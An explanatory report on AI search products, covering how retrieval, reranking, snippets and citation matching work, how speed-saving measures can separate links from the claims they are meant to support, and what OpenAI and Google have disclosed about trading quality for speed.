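# Speed and Citation Accuracy in AI Search Products

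## How AI search products answer, and what makes a citation accurate

An AI search product is a chat or search service that retrieves web pages and writes an answer with links to them. Examples include ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries that Google places among its ordinary results. These products write their answers with a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. The model can answer many questions from its training alone, but then it has no page to link to and lacks information from after its training ended. The product therefore looks up pages first and gives the model text from them along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

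The links in an AI search answer let a reader check it, provided that each linked page supports the sentence beside it. Searching widely, opening pages and comparing the finished text with them can all make that more likely, but each adds to the user's wait. A company that speeds up its answers by doing less of this work may make its citations less accurate, and the size of that risk depends on which steps it cuts back.

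### From question to answer

When a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, an example from Google's guide for website owners, an AI search product first routes the question. Routing is the automatic decision whether to search the web and which model or amount of reasoning (intermediate text that a model writes before its answer) to use. ChatGPT may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on manually, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems determine that one adds something to the ordinary results, and often none appears, according to Google's *AI features and your website*.

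Routing also determines how much work the product does. OpenAI describes three kinds of search to developers. In the quickest, the model sends the user's query to the search tool and answers from the top results, with no planning. In agentic search, the model runs a search, analyzes the results, and then searches again or stops. In deep research, the most extensive kind, the model opens and reads many pages. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, tells its customers that deep research can take several minutes and suits work where completeness matters more than speed.

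Next the model turns the question into search queries. For the lawn, Google's example has one query about the best herbicides, another about removing weeds without chemicals and a third about prevention. Google calls this query fan-out and runs the queries at the same time. In a podcast reported on by Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said the system retrieves results for each query and then combines them into one answer. ChatGPT can also search in sequence. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks about cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT sends a keyword version of the question to a search partner, reviews the results and then sends a narrower query about one drug candidate. It could not have run both queries at the same time, because the wording of the second comes from the results of the first. If none of the lawn queries covers reseeding, the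 model may still write about it from its training, with no suitable page to cite.

Retrieval finds candidate pages or passages, but only roughly, because it has to search an enormous index quickly. Many systems add reranking, a second, slower step that reorders the best candidates by relevance. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) built a research system with both stages. They cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and fetched the 30 best chunks for each question with BM25, a formula that scores matching words. A neural ranking model then reordered the 30, and only the top five went to the language model, so the other 25 could not inform the answer.

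The model then reads the search results, but it may not read whole pages. Some results are snippets, short extracts that a search tool returns without opening the page. According to Google documentation quoted in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026), Google passes snippets from the ranked results to the model as a basis for an AI Overview. Google's guide for website owners adds that its systems review specific information from the retrieved pages, but doesn't specify how much of each page. OpenAI's developer tools let reasoning models open a page and search for text inside it as separate actions. A reader who follows a link gets the whole page, and so may see material that the model did not.

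Designs differ most in how they attach links. In some, the model produces each link together with the sentence, while in others the system matches links to the text after it is written. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found 126 approaches that draw on outside sources. Of these, 58% retrieved the evidence before writing and 18% looked for it afterwards; most of the rest worked from text that the user supplied. These figures describe published research, and commercial products may divide quite differently. A system that retrieves pages before writing may still add its links afterwards. Wallat and colleagues describe designs in which the model reads retrieved pages and writes without links, and a second search then finds sources for what it wrote. Google has stated that its models identify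 more supporting pages while generating a response, so some links in an AI Overview may lead to pages that were not used to write it.

The last step is displaying the sources. Google chooses which supporting links to show by weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. It may show them as icons in the text, grouped cards or a carousel, and a card or carousel need not tie a link to any one sentence. ChatGPT puts citations in the text, but its Sources button also lists other relevant links, so a page in that list need not support anything in the answer.

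### Two measures of the wait

Latency is the time a user waits, and evaluators can measure it to the first word or to the complete answer. These times differ because a product can show text while the model is still writing. Every step that must finish before the writing starts delays both. Retrieval requires the queries, reranking requires the candidates, and the product cannot open a page until the search has returned its address. Steps of the same kind can overlap, so three simultaneous searches take as long as the slowest one.

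Suppose, with invented timings, that routing takes 0.2 seconds, rewriting the query 0.5, the slowest of three parallel searches 0.9, reranking 0.2, opening pages 1.5 and reading them 0.4. The first word appears after 3.7 seconds. If the model then writes for 4 seconds and cites as it goes, the answer is complete at 7.7 seconds. If the product instead spends another second matching links after the text is written, the text is complete at 7.7 seconds and the links at 8.7. Reading snippets instead of pages would take at least 1.5 seconds off both the wait for the first word and the wait for the complete answer. Dropping the matching step would shorten only the wait for the complete answer. In agentic search, each further round that depends on the previous round's results adds its full length to both waits.

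Checking the whole answer before displaying it delays the first word most. The check cannot finish until the last sentence is written, so with a one-second check the user would see nothing for 8.7 seconds, and then the whole answer would appear at once. Schwartz notes that Google applies checks before it shows a response. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, the document behind Schwartz's article, covers the accuracy of both links and responses.

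### Support, precision and recall

A citation supports a claim if the linked page states or entails the claim beside the link. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had human judges audit four early products using a simple test. The cited pages support a claim if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to the cited pages, [claim]" in the context of the question and the answer.

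Two shares summarize a whole answer:

citation precision = links that support their claim ÷ all links

citation recall = claims that their links fully support ÷ all claims that need support

Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the outside world needs support, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". The only exceptions are things like a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

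Here is an invented answer to the lawn question, with five claims and six links.

| Claim | Links | What the linked pages contain | Full support? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mowing high shades out weed seedlings. | 1, 2 | Both state the claim | Yes |
| Pre-emergent herbicide has to go down before weed seeds sprout. | 3 | States the claim | Yes |
| Dandelions can regrow from a piece of root. | 4 | States the claim | Yes |
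| Early autumn is a good time to reseed cool-season grass. | 5 | Advice on reseeding, with no season | No |
| Household vinegar reliably kills dandelions down to the root. | 6 | A warning that the root often survives | No |

Links 1 to 4 support their claims, so precision is 4/6, or about 67%. Three claims have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Liu and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is 63% here. Deleting links 5 and 6 would raise precision to 100% without improving the answer, because recall would stay at 60% and the two doubtful claims would remain, now without links. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer citing every page on the internet for every sentence would have high recall and low precision.

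Precision is harder to count when a page supports only part of a claim. Suppose the first claim read "Mowing high and watering deeply both hold weeds back", and page 1 covered only the mowing and page 2 only the watering. Liu and colleagues would accept both links, because the pages cover the claim together and neither does so alone, so precision would stay at 4/6. If each link had to support the whole claim by itself, precision would fall to 2/6. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the page supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 metrics in the papers they surveyed and criticize the inconsistent terminology, so precision figures from two studies are hard to compare without knowing the rule behind each.

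The unit of counting also affects the score. Liu and colleagues scored sentences, though they acknowledge that one sentence can hold several claims and that a link at its end may cover all of them or only the last. With the same facts and pages, the lawn answer's score would depend on which claims shared a sentence. If it joined its third and fourth claims, two of its four sentences would have full support, or 50%. If it joined the fourth and fifth instead, three of the four would, or 75%.

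Links on trivial words can also inflate a score. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer had five links on the word "novel" and on the title, which was already in the question, but none on "three months", which was what the user had asked for.

### How a link can fail

The most obvious citation failure is a link that does not open. Wallat and colleagues note that language models answering without retrieval often produce broken links or invent titles and authors. A reader can detect these errors with one click. Broken links should be less common when a search tool supplies the address, though a page can still move or disappear after the search engine has recorded it.

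A link can also open an unrelated page, for instance when the system takes a claim from one retrieved page and attaches the address of another. A reader who clicked the link for the herbicide claim and landed on a page about mortgage rates would notice at once. The error is much harder to catch when the page is on the right topic but lacks the claim. Link 5 looks right, and the reader has to read the whole page to find that it gives no season. Wallat and colleagues give another example, in which the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin" links to a document about Berlin's nightlife that shares little more with the sentence than the city's name.

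Link 6 is worse because its page contradicts the claim. The product had access to evidence against its own sentence, whether or not the model read that part of the page. Liu and colleagues' scale counts both irrelevant and contradicting pages as "no support", so a precision figure does not separate the two.

A link can also support a claim even though the model did not rely on it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, in which the model produces an answer from its training and then finds a retrieved document that agrees. Such a link works well for a reader who only wants to verify the claim. But the same process can attach a link when what the model learned in training was wrong, or when the page merely contains the right words, and these cases look alike on screen. Liu made a similar point in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), writing that it was unclear how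 often these models used the search results and how often they answered independently of them.

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved text. They took short statements that the model had already linked to a source, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", appended each one without context to a different document, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document for the statement in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document was random, 57% when the model had previously rated it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

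The paper's abstract presents the 57% as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. The test doesn't support a claim that broad, because it measured how often the model would link to a planted phrase, and ordinary links may arise that way much less often. It does show that, in at least one model, a few matching words can be enough for the model to link to a document.

### Truth, support and speed

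An answer can be true even though the linked page doesn't support it, as with Berlin and the nightlife page. Checking the answer against known facts would not catch this fault. Checking links, in turn, would not catch a false answer if the linked page makes the same false claim. For example, if an answer stated that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon and linked to a travel blog that says so, citation precision would count the link as a success.

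An evaluator cannot tell from a bad link alone whether speed caused it. Link 5 may be there because the model read a snippet about reseeding and never opened the page. But the model could equally have opened the page and misread it, or taken the season from its training, or the page's owner may have edited the text since. To test whether speed is the cause, an evaluator has to run the same question through the same system many times, because answers vary from run to run. The model and the available pages must stay the same, and only the time-saving step should change. For example, the model could read only snippets in one set of runs and open the pages in the other. The evaluator can attribute the bad links to speed only if the runs meant to be faster are in fact faster, and judges who do not know which runs were which find bad links more often in them.

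Comparing two finished products, or a fast and a slow mode of one, doesn't show how speed affects citation accuracy unless the evaluator can hold everything else constant. Google says that AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, may use different models and techniques, so a difference between their links could come from the model as easily as from the time spent. A log of the text given to the model would help explain a particular bad link, but without also running the model on the whole page, the evaluator can't rule out that it would have made the same mistake.

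## How time-saving measures can separate a link from its claim

A product can answer faster without giving up any evidence. If it runs three searches at the same time instead of one after another, the model gets the same pages sooner. Running only one of the three also saves time, but the model gets fewer pages. To tell whether a change has removed anything a link depends on, an engineer can check whether the model, the text that reaches it and the checks on its answer have all stayed the same.

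The design of AI search products gives reason to expect a particular fault from each kind of omission, but it can't show how often these faults occur in practice. Much also depends on how the product attaches its links.

### Citing while writing

A Google patent, *Generative summaries for search results*, describes how a model can produce links together with its text. Google filed it in March 2023 and received it that September, according to Search Engine Roundtable. The site also reported a belief that the patent was behind the Search Generative Experience, the forerunner of AI Overviews. The patent is evidence of a design that Google thought worth protecting, but Schwartz (2023) cautioned that holding it doesn't mean Google Search works as it describes.

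In this design, the system adds a short label, such as S1 or S2, before or after the text from each document. The model reads the labelled text and writes a summary, in which it can place a label before or after a passage. Software then turns the label into a link to that document. The model produces the label much as it produces any other word, and this procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the document, though the patent describes such a comparison as an additional or alternative step. A label may stand for a whole document or part of one. In Google's search tool for businesses, citations refer to short chunks of text only if the operator turned on that setting, according to Google Cloud's *Get search summaries (Legacy)*.

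Some systems produce a cited answer in several steps. Command R+, the Cohere model that Wallat and colleagues tested, first predicts which retrieved documents are relevant and which of those it should cite. It then writes the answer without citations and finally writes it again with them.

The usual mistake may be citing the wrong document for a fact that the system did retrieve. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) examined facts that the cited documents did not support in answers from a system under development at Amazon. With one model, about 80% of those facts appeared in another retrieved document. Across four models, the share ranged from 67% to 91%. The audit checked only whether each fact appeared in the retrieved text, so the model may still have taken some of these facts from its training. Models can also omit citations. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for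 Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) found that two small models of the time left 55% and 62% of their sentences uncited, despite instructions to cite.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) looks inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to find out what makes it add a citation. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. They then copied activations, the numbers that a model computes for each word at each layer, from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence with a period.

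The question was identical in both runs, yet copying the activation at its word "Uganda" from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. That activation seems to record that the name also occurs in the document. If the citation depended on where the answer came from, the activation at the answer word, "Kampala", should have been among the most decisive, but it was not. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

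If larger models work the same way, name matching would be a poor guide in a search product, where nearly every retrieved page names the subject of the question. But the experiment used one model with 8 billion parameters and mostly one document at a time. The unrelated sentences were also random, so the experiment did not test the case that matters most for on-topic links, such as a document about Uganda that does not name its capital. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) reports a related problem in two other models, which learned to insert citation numbers in suitable places without basing their claims on the cited source.

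### Citing afterwards

The Google patent also confirms that links can come from matching the text to documents after the model has written it. The system works through the summary in portions, each perhaps a sentence or part of one:

1. It picks a candidate document. This can be one that the model read, or a top result of a new search for the portion itself.
2. It converts the portion and a passage of the document into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
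3. It measures the distance between the two lists. If the distance is below a threshold, the system treats the document as verifying the portion and adds the link.
4. If not, it tries another candidate, up to a limit. A portion with no close match stays without a link.

The model may even have written the summary from the query alone, without reading any of the pages that the system later links to.

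The research feature of Anthropic's assistant Claude also adds citations after writing, but it uses a language model instead of distances. A separate model called the CitationAgent receives the finished report and the documents and finds the places that need citations, according to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*. This takes longer than comparing two lists of numbers, but a language model can account for words such as "not" or "forecast" that barely change the distance.

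The fastest way to match a claim to a source is to count the words they share, but this can pick the wrong page. In an invented example, a model writes, "Weekday cycling on Harbour Street rose 18% after the protected lane opened." It has retrieved a council announcement that says, "The protected lane on Harbour Street opened in May to encourage cycling," and a traffic report that says, "Weekday bike trips along Harbour Street were up 18% a year after the new lane came in." Ignoring small words like "on" and "the", the announcement shares six words with the claim (protected, lane, Harbour, Street, opened, cycling) and the report shares five (weekday, Harbour, Street, 18%, lane). The link therefore goes to the announcement, which is on the right topic but doesn't contain the 18% figure.

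Embeddings deal better with paraphrase, which defeats word counting, as *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) also points out. They can still fail on a single decisive word. One method that Maheshwari and colleagues tried takes each word of the claim, finds its closest match anywhere in the document, and averages the scores:

score = (sum of each word's best match) ÷ (number of words in the claim)

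Suppose the claim has nine important words. On a page that gives a different figure, eight of them match at 0.95 and "18%" matches "31%" at 0.50, for an average of 0.90. A page that gives the right figure in quite different language might match at 0.85 throughout and rank lower. These scores are invented, but many good matches can hide a bad one in any simple average. The Amazon team also trained a version of the model on pairs of similar documents, only one of which supported the claim, to teach it to tell them apart.

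More careful matching takes longer. In Maheshwari and colleagues' tests, nine in ten claims took no more than 0.014 seconds with word counting, 0.389 seconds with embeddings and 1.586 seconds with a language model. At those upper limits, matching ten claims one after another would take 0.14, 3.9 or 15.9 seconds. A company that wants fast answers therefore has a reason to choose a cruder method. All the Amazon methods also keep the number of links the model gave each claim and change only where they point. A claim that no retrieved document supports therefore still gets a link, whereas the threshold in Google's patent would allow the system to leave that claim without one.

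An entailment model asks a more suitable question than a distance does, namely whether the document implies the claim. Qi and colleagues note that such models can also fall back on shallow cues, and may miss support that lies in two documents together. They add that neither similarity nor entailment reveals whether the document influenced the answer. Their own method compares the model's predictions for each word with and without the retrieved documents:

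shift at word *i* = KL(P with documents ‖ P without documents)

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities differs from another. Where the difference is large, the method traces it to the document words that contributed most and cites the documents they came from. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed product. The model can also misread a page it relied on.

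### What each omission removes

The table lists the fault that each time-saving measure could be expected to cause and the trace it would leave. Most of these traces are visible only in the product's own logs.

| Measure | Work skipped and time saved | Link fault to expect | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering without a search | All searching and reading, so most of the wait for the first word | No link, a dead link from memory, or a link that merely looks suitable | No search in the log |
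| One query instead of several | Little time if the queries would run in parallel, a full round each if they would run in sequence | A claim about one part of the question links to a page about another part | Faults cluster in the parts that the query left out |
| Fewer or less carefully ranked pages | Fetching and scoring candidates, often a fraction of a second | A link to a second-best page | A supporting page was available but never reached the model |
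| Snippets instead of pages | Opening and reading pages, often a second or more | A lost condition, date or qualification | The claim fits the snippet but not the page |
| Compressed text | Part of the model's reading time, minus the time that compression takes | As with snippets, plus facts from two pages run together | The claim fits the shortened text but not the original |
| Smaller model or less reasoning | Thinking time, and some time on every word | The right fact with the wrong source, or a misread page | The supporting text was in front of the model |
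| Stored results | A new search, and perhaps opening the pages | The page has changed since | The claim fits an older version of the page |
| Citing afterwards | Choosing sources during writing, so the text can appear sooner | A page on the topic that lacks the claim | The model never read the linked page, or the link arrived after the text |
| Text before the search ends | Waiting for the slowest search | Early sentences come from training, with links added later | The sentence is older than the arrival of its source |
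| No final check | Comparing claims with pages, from milliseconds to many seconds | Faults from earlier steps stay in the answer | The same check, run later, finds them |

Some of these measures have rules for when to use them. The Google patent describes adding results for related queries only when the results for the original query are poor or too similar. This saves computing power, but when a question has two parts, the original search can return good, varied results that all concern one part. The patent also describes choosing a smaller language model when the task does not require a larger one. How well that works depends on whether the system can recognize a hard question before trying to answer it.

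A patent application from Glean, which sells search software to companies, describes a system that measures the latency of generating a summary and uses it to choose a subset of the search results, according to the patent analysis firm Patsnap. A product built this way could use fewer sources for the same question at a busy hour. If the missing sources mattered, links that don't support their claims would become more common whenever the servers slowed down, and the company could see that in its logs.

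How the system picks a snippet matters as much as the snippet's length. Under the Google patent, a system may choose a snippet because it contains words from the query. Such a snippet will tend to repeat the question and may leave out a condition that limits the answer but comes a sentence later. DEJAN, a search marketing firm, inferred from the outside how Google selects extracts for its model. It concluded that the system took opening paragraphs almost whole and skipped some later sections entirely. If that is right, the bias would cause the most trouble with long reports that put their figures near the end.

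The system in the Google patent can also summarize retrieved text that is too long for the model, possibly using a separate language model. The answer then cites the original web page, even though the answering model worked from the summary. If the summary changed "up to 18%" to "18%", the answering model could copy it accurately and still cite a page that doesn't support the claim.

Stored results can leave a link that doesn't support its claim, even when the model makes no mistake. A shop's page may have shown $40 when the search product saved it and $55 when the reader opens it. A page can also change after a fresh search, so an evaluator needs the retrieval time and the page's history to tell whether the stored copy caused the mismatch.

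### One claim, with and without the omissions

Suppose a user asks how much the Harbour Street bike lane increased cycling. A careful version of a product opens the pages and shows its first sentence only after completing it and checking the link. A fast version doesn't open the pages or check the link. The times below, which are also invented, show how long the user waits for the first text.

| Step | Careful version | Fast version |
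| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Search | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Opening pages | 1.2 s | skipped |
| Reranking | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Model's first word | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Finishing and checking the first sentence | 1.5 s | skipped |
| Total | 3.9 s | 1.2 s |

Both versions find the same two pages. The traffic report gives the measured rise of 18% in its seventh paragraph. A newspaper article published before the lane opened contains the sentence "The council forecast a 31% rise in cycling on Harbour Street within a year."

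The careful version opens both pages, and reranking ranks the report's seventh paragraph first. The model writes that weekday cycling rose 18% and links to the report. The check compares this sentence with the paragraph and passes it. The user sees the sentence after 3.9 seconds.

The fast version has only snippets. The report's snippet comes from its introduction, which has no figures. The newspaper's snippet begins mid-sentence: "a 31% rise in cycling on Harbour Street within a year". The model writes that cycling rose 31% within a year and links to the newspaper. The first word of the answer appears after 1.2 seconds.

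The link was bad because the snippet cut off the words "The council forecast", which showed that the figure was a prediction. The model copied the figure correctly and cited the page it came from, so tracing the link through the model's internals would reveal nothing unusual. A reader who follows the link will find "31%" on the page and will notice the error only by reading the whole sentence.

Restoring only the check would bring the wait to 2.7 seconds and might not help. If the check compares the claim only with the snippet, the claim will pass because the two agree. Restoring only the step that opens the page would bring the wait to 2.4 seconds, and the model could then read the word "forecast" and find the measured figure. A check that opened the cited page would also catch the error, but it would use up much of the time the product had saved.

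A check takes even longer if it has to find the source first. *CiteCheck* (2026), a system for verifying references in scientific writing, took an average of 8.72 seconds to search for possible matches for each reference, before any language model judged them. An AI search product has usually found the page already, so it can avoid most of that wait by keeping the text.

### Text already on the screen

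A product could open the pages, show its sentence as the model writes it, and run the check in the background. The first word would then appear after 2.4 seconds instead of 3.9, but the check would finish 1.5 seconds after the reader started reading. By then the reader may have copied the figure or closed the page.

Amazon's cloud service gives developers two settings for a filter that screens a model's output for inappropriate content. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), the default setting holds each piece of text until the filter has scanned it. The other setting sends the text immediately and scans it in the background. If the filter then finds a problem, it blocks later pieces, but the user has already received the earlier ones. A citation check would involve the same choice between delaying text and sending it unchecked.

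A product can still correct an answer after showing it by crossing out a sentence, adding a warning or replacing a link, which helps a reader who is still looking. It can also show the sentence and hold back only the link. Maheshwari and colleagues designed their methods to work while the model is still writing, so the text doesn't have to wait for the whole answer to pass a check. Holding back the link works when the sentence is right but the source is wrong. If no page supports the sentence, as with the 31% rise, there is no better link to add, and the reader has already seen the claim.

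### Saving time without removing evidence

Engineers can cut much of the wait in an AI search product without making its links less accurate. Anthropic writes that its early research agents searched one step at a time, which was "painfully slow". The company then had the lead agent start three to five helpers at once, each using three or more tools in parallel. This let the agents do more searching in less time, and the company's engineers report that it cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. A simple question that needs only one search would gain little.

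The careful version of the Harbour Street answer could take 1.9 seconds instead of 3.9, with the same evidence and the same check. Opening both pages might take 0.2 seconds instead of 1.2 if a better index already held their full text, and faster chips might finish and check the sentence in 0.5 seconds instead of 1.5. The index would have to be fresh, or the problem of stored results would return.

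It isn't always clear whether a time-saving measure will separate a link from its claim. *RAC* (2024) describes a method for correcting the facts in a model's answer with one retrieval and one round of correction. Some earlier methods searched again for every sentence or repeated the correction several times. The new method was between 2 and 40 times faster in a test on biographies. One search may find everything that ten would for a short biography, but when an answer covers several subjects, the other nine searches might have found the only page that supports a claim.

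Giving the model less text can also improve its links. A model that tends to name the wrong source, like the one in the Amazon system, has fewer wrong sources to choose from with three documents than with ten. Good reranking makes this possible by taking a little time to remove distracting passages. A smaller model doesn't have to cite less accurately if the product uses some of the saved time to correct its links, as Maheshwari and colleagues found with one of their models.

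### What experiments should find

If this reasoning is right, what is cut from the text should matter more than how much is cut. Shortening should reduce citation precision only when it removes words that support or limit a claim, so precision should fall first for claims with figures, dates and conditions. If the cuts remove mostly distracting passages, precision should hold steady or rise.

Extra searches should raise citation recall most on questions with several parts, where one query leaves some claims without a source. They should help little when the question asks for a single fact that the first search already found, and they might lower citation precision by giving the model more documents to mix up.

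When a system writes an answer first and then adds links by similarity, more of the links should lead to pages that cover the topic but don't contain the claim. Using a language model or an entailment model to compare the claim with the page should reduce these errors but take longer. Checking claims against full pages should catch more bad links than checking them against snippets, especially when a snippet leaves out a condition stated on the page.

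A change that saves time only by making the product more efficient should not change citation precision or recall beyond the normal variation between runs. If they fall by more than that, either the change also altered what the model read or how the product checked it, or this account of the causes is incomplete.

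## What companies say about trading quality for speed

Companies sometimes publish when and why they made a product faster, but they rarely report how the change affected its citations. OpenAI's release notes record several changes that shorten the wait in ChatGPT, and a US court has described a faster, lower-quality search that Google uses for its AI models. These documents are good evidence of which time-saving measures the companies chose, but they contain no measurements of whether citations got worse as a result.

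### Less thinking by default

GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model in ChatGPT, had several settings for how long it thought before answering. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two of them, Light and Standard, because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). On February 3 it made another small cut to Standard, this time "based on testing". The next day it restored the thinking time for a third setting, Extended, which it had reduced by mistake in the January update 25 days earlier.

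OpenAI doesn't give the size of any of these cuts. It says it periodically adjusts default thinking times, using experiments to balance answer quality against speed, so it evidently expects the two to conflict at times. It doesn't define answer quality. If the experiments depend on which answers users prefer, the results will always reflect the shorter wait, but they will reflect a bad link only when a user opens the page and reads it. Citations could then get worse without the experiments showing it.

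Less thinking could affect links because the model has less opportunity to compare each sentence with the source it cites. In agentic search, the model may also stop searching sooner, because its reasoning determines whether it searches again. OpenAI doesn't report whether either happened with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

An evaluator could have used the mistake with Extended as a test by running the same 500 questions on that setting in early January, in late January and again after February 4. If bad links had become more common in the second round and less common in the third, gradual changes to the web would have been an unlikely explanation. But the evaluator would have needed to collect the first set of answers before anyone knew a change was coming.

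OpenAI has also offered a model that trades speed for quality. In June 2025 it released o3-pro, a version of its o3 model designed to think for longer, and recommended it for hard questions where reliability mattered more than speed and a wait of a few minutes was worthwhile. OpenAI reports that expert reviewers preferred o3-pro's answers to o3's in every category tested and rated them higher for accuracy. Because both versions use the same underlying model, this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of extra thinking than most comparisons of two products. But OpenAI reported nothing about links.

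### Changes to when ChatGPT searches and thinks

On April 22, 2026, OpenAI introduced Fast answers, a quicker way for ChatGPT to respond to common questions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give two examples, a request to see the Seven Wonders of the World and a question about which football team has won the most Super Bowls. The feature is used when a question needs no personal information and ChatGPT "has a high-confidence answer ready". That wording suggests the answers are prepared in advance, but OpenAI doesn't explain how the feature works.

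The announcement doesn't mention links or sources either. Elsewhere OpenAI says only that responses using web search "may include citations", so it is unclear whether a Fast answer has any. If it has none, its citation recall is zero, even if the answer is accurate. If it has stored links, they could go out of date. This is a risk for the Super Bowl record, which can change every February, but not for the list of ancient wonders.

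Users can turn off Fast answers in their settings, so they can ask the same question with and without the feature and compare the links. Fast answers ignore past chats and memory, so a fair comparison requires memory to be off in both cases.

On September 14, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from automatically switching Plus and Pro subscribers from Instant, its quick setting, to Thinking, except for safety reasons. Subscribers can still choose a slower setting themselves. OpenAI gave no reason for the change, which could have been about speed, cost or complaints about unpredictable waits. Subscribers who stay on Instant will now get quick answers even to questions the software would once have treated as hard. They have to judge whether a question is hard before seeing the answer, as the software did before.

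GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT on October 7, can begin answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and then add more findings. This is the "text before the search ends" measure from the earlier table. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model withdraws or corrects earlier text if a later search contradicts it. An evaluator could find out when the links arrive by recording the screen and noting when each sentence and link appears.

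Some of OpenAI's other changes do not necessarily remove any evidence. On October 16 it announced faster responses from GPT-6 Pro, along with several agents that can work on parts of a task at the same time. In September it introduced a $500-a-month plan with faster service for GPT-6 Astra, the same model that other subscribers use at normal speed. If the extra speed comes only from more or better hardware, the citations should be as good as before. ChatGPT's voice mode now has a wider range of short phrases for telling users that it is searching, which may make the wait easier without shortening the search.

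### FastSearch

The clearest public account of a company accepting poorer search results for speed comes from the government's antitrust case against Google. In its September opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google grounds its Gemini models with a proprietary technology called FastSearch, which gives the model a short ranked list of web results. Citing testimony from Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, the court wrote that FastSearch is quicker than ordinary Google Search because "it retrieves fewer documents, but the resulting quality is lower".

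FastSearch is based on a set of ranking signals called RankEmbed. A redacted document from the case, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, describes RankEmbed as turning queries and documents into embeddings. It then scores each document with a dot product:

score = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ

The *q*s are the numbers that represent the query, and the *d*s are the numbers that represent the document. A search engine can compute the *d*s in advance, so it only has to multiply and add while the user waits. According to the source document, the method is extremely fast and works well on common queries but "can perform poorly for tail queries", meaning rare ones.

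The invented question about cycling on Harbour Street, used earlier, would be a tail query. If FastSearch has the same weakness, it should affect links most for local and obscure questions, and an evaluator who tested only popular questions could miss it.

The court compared FastSearch's results with those of ordinary Search, so its finding concerns the quality of the results the model receives. A short list can still include the page that supports a claim, and the model may cite it correctly. If that page is missing, the model may leave the claim out, which would make the answer less complete. It may also make the claim without a link, which would lower citation recall, or cite a page that is on the topic but doesn't support the claim, which would lower both recall and precision. The opinion doesn't show how often any of these happens.

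The court's account of FastSearch covers its use in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, a Google Cloud service that other companies can use to ground their own AI products, but doesn't mention AI Overviews. The Gemini app also gets parts of other Search features, such as the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things, which could make up for some of what FastSearch misses. Outside customers don't get these features. To protect its intellectual property, Google also gives them only information from the FastSearch results, not the ranked results themselves. A customer whose product cites a poor source therefore can't check the ranked results for a better page that the model passed over.

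A Microsoft witness testified that retrieval quality matters because AI products treat search results as fact, so poor results directly affect the answer. Another witness said that Bing's ranking determines the order of the citations in Microsoft's Copilot. OpenAI's witness described quality problems with outside search providers, which led the company to build its own index. Perplexity's witness said that its product retrieves snippets from high-quality sources, ranks them and has a language model write the answer. This was a short summary for a court, and Perplexity may sometimes open whole pages too, but it suggests that the product normally uses snippets.

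### What a delay costs a search company

Search companies measured the harm caused by slow results long before they offered written answers. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes experiments in which Google deliberately delayed results for one group of users and compared that group with a control group. Google added the delay before the page's header, after the header or after the advertisements.

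| Added delay | Position of the delay | Duration | Change in daily searches per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 ms | Before the header | 4 weeks | No figure given |
| 100 ms | Before the header | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| 200 ms | After the header | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| 400 ms | After the header | 6 weeks | −0.59% |
| 200 ms | After the ads | 4 weeks | −0.30% |

A fall of 0.59% means about six fewer searches in every thousand. No single user would notice that, but it matters to a company that sells advertising beside its results. Among people who were in the 400 ms experiment from the beginning, the loss grew from 0.44% in the first three weeks to 0.74% in the last three. After Google removed the delay, these users still searched 0.21% less than the control group over the next five weeks.

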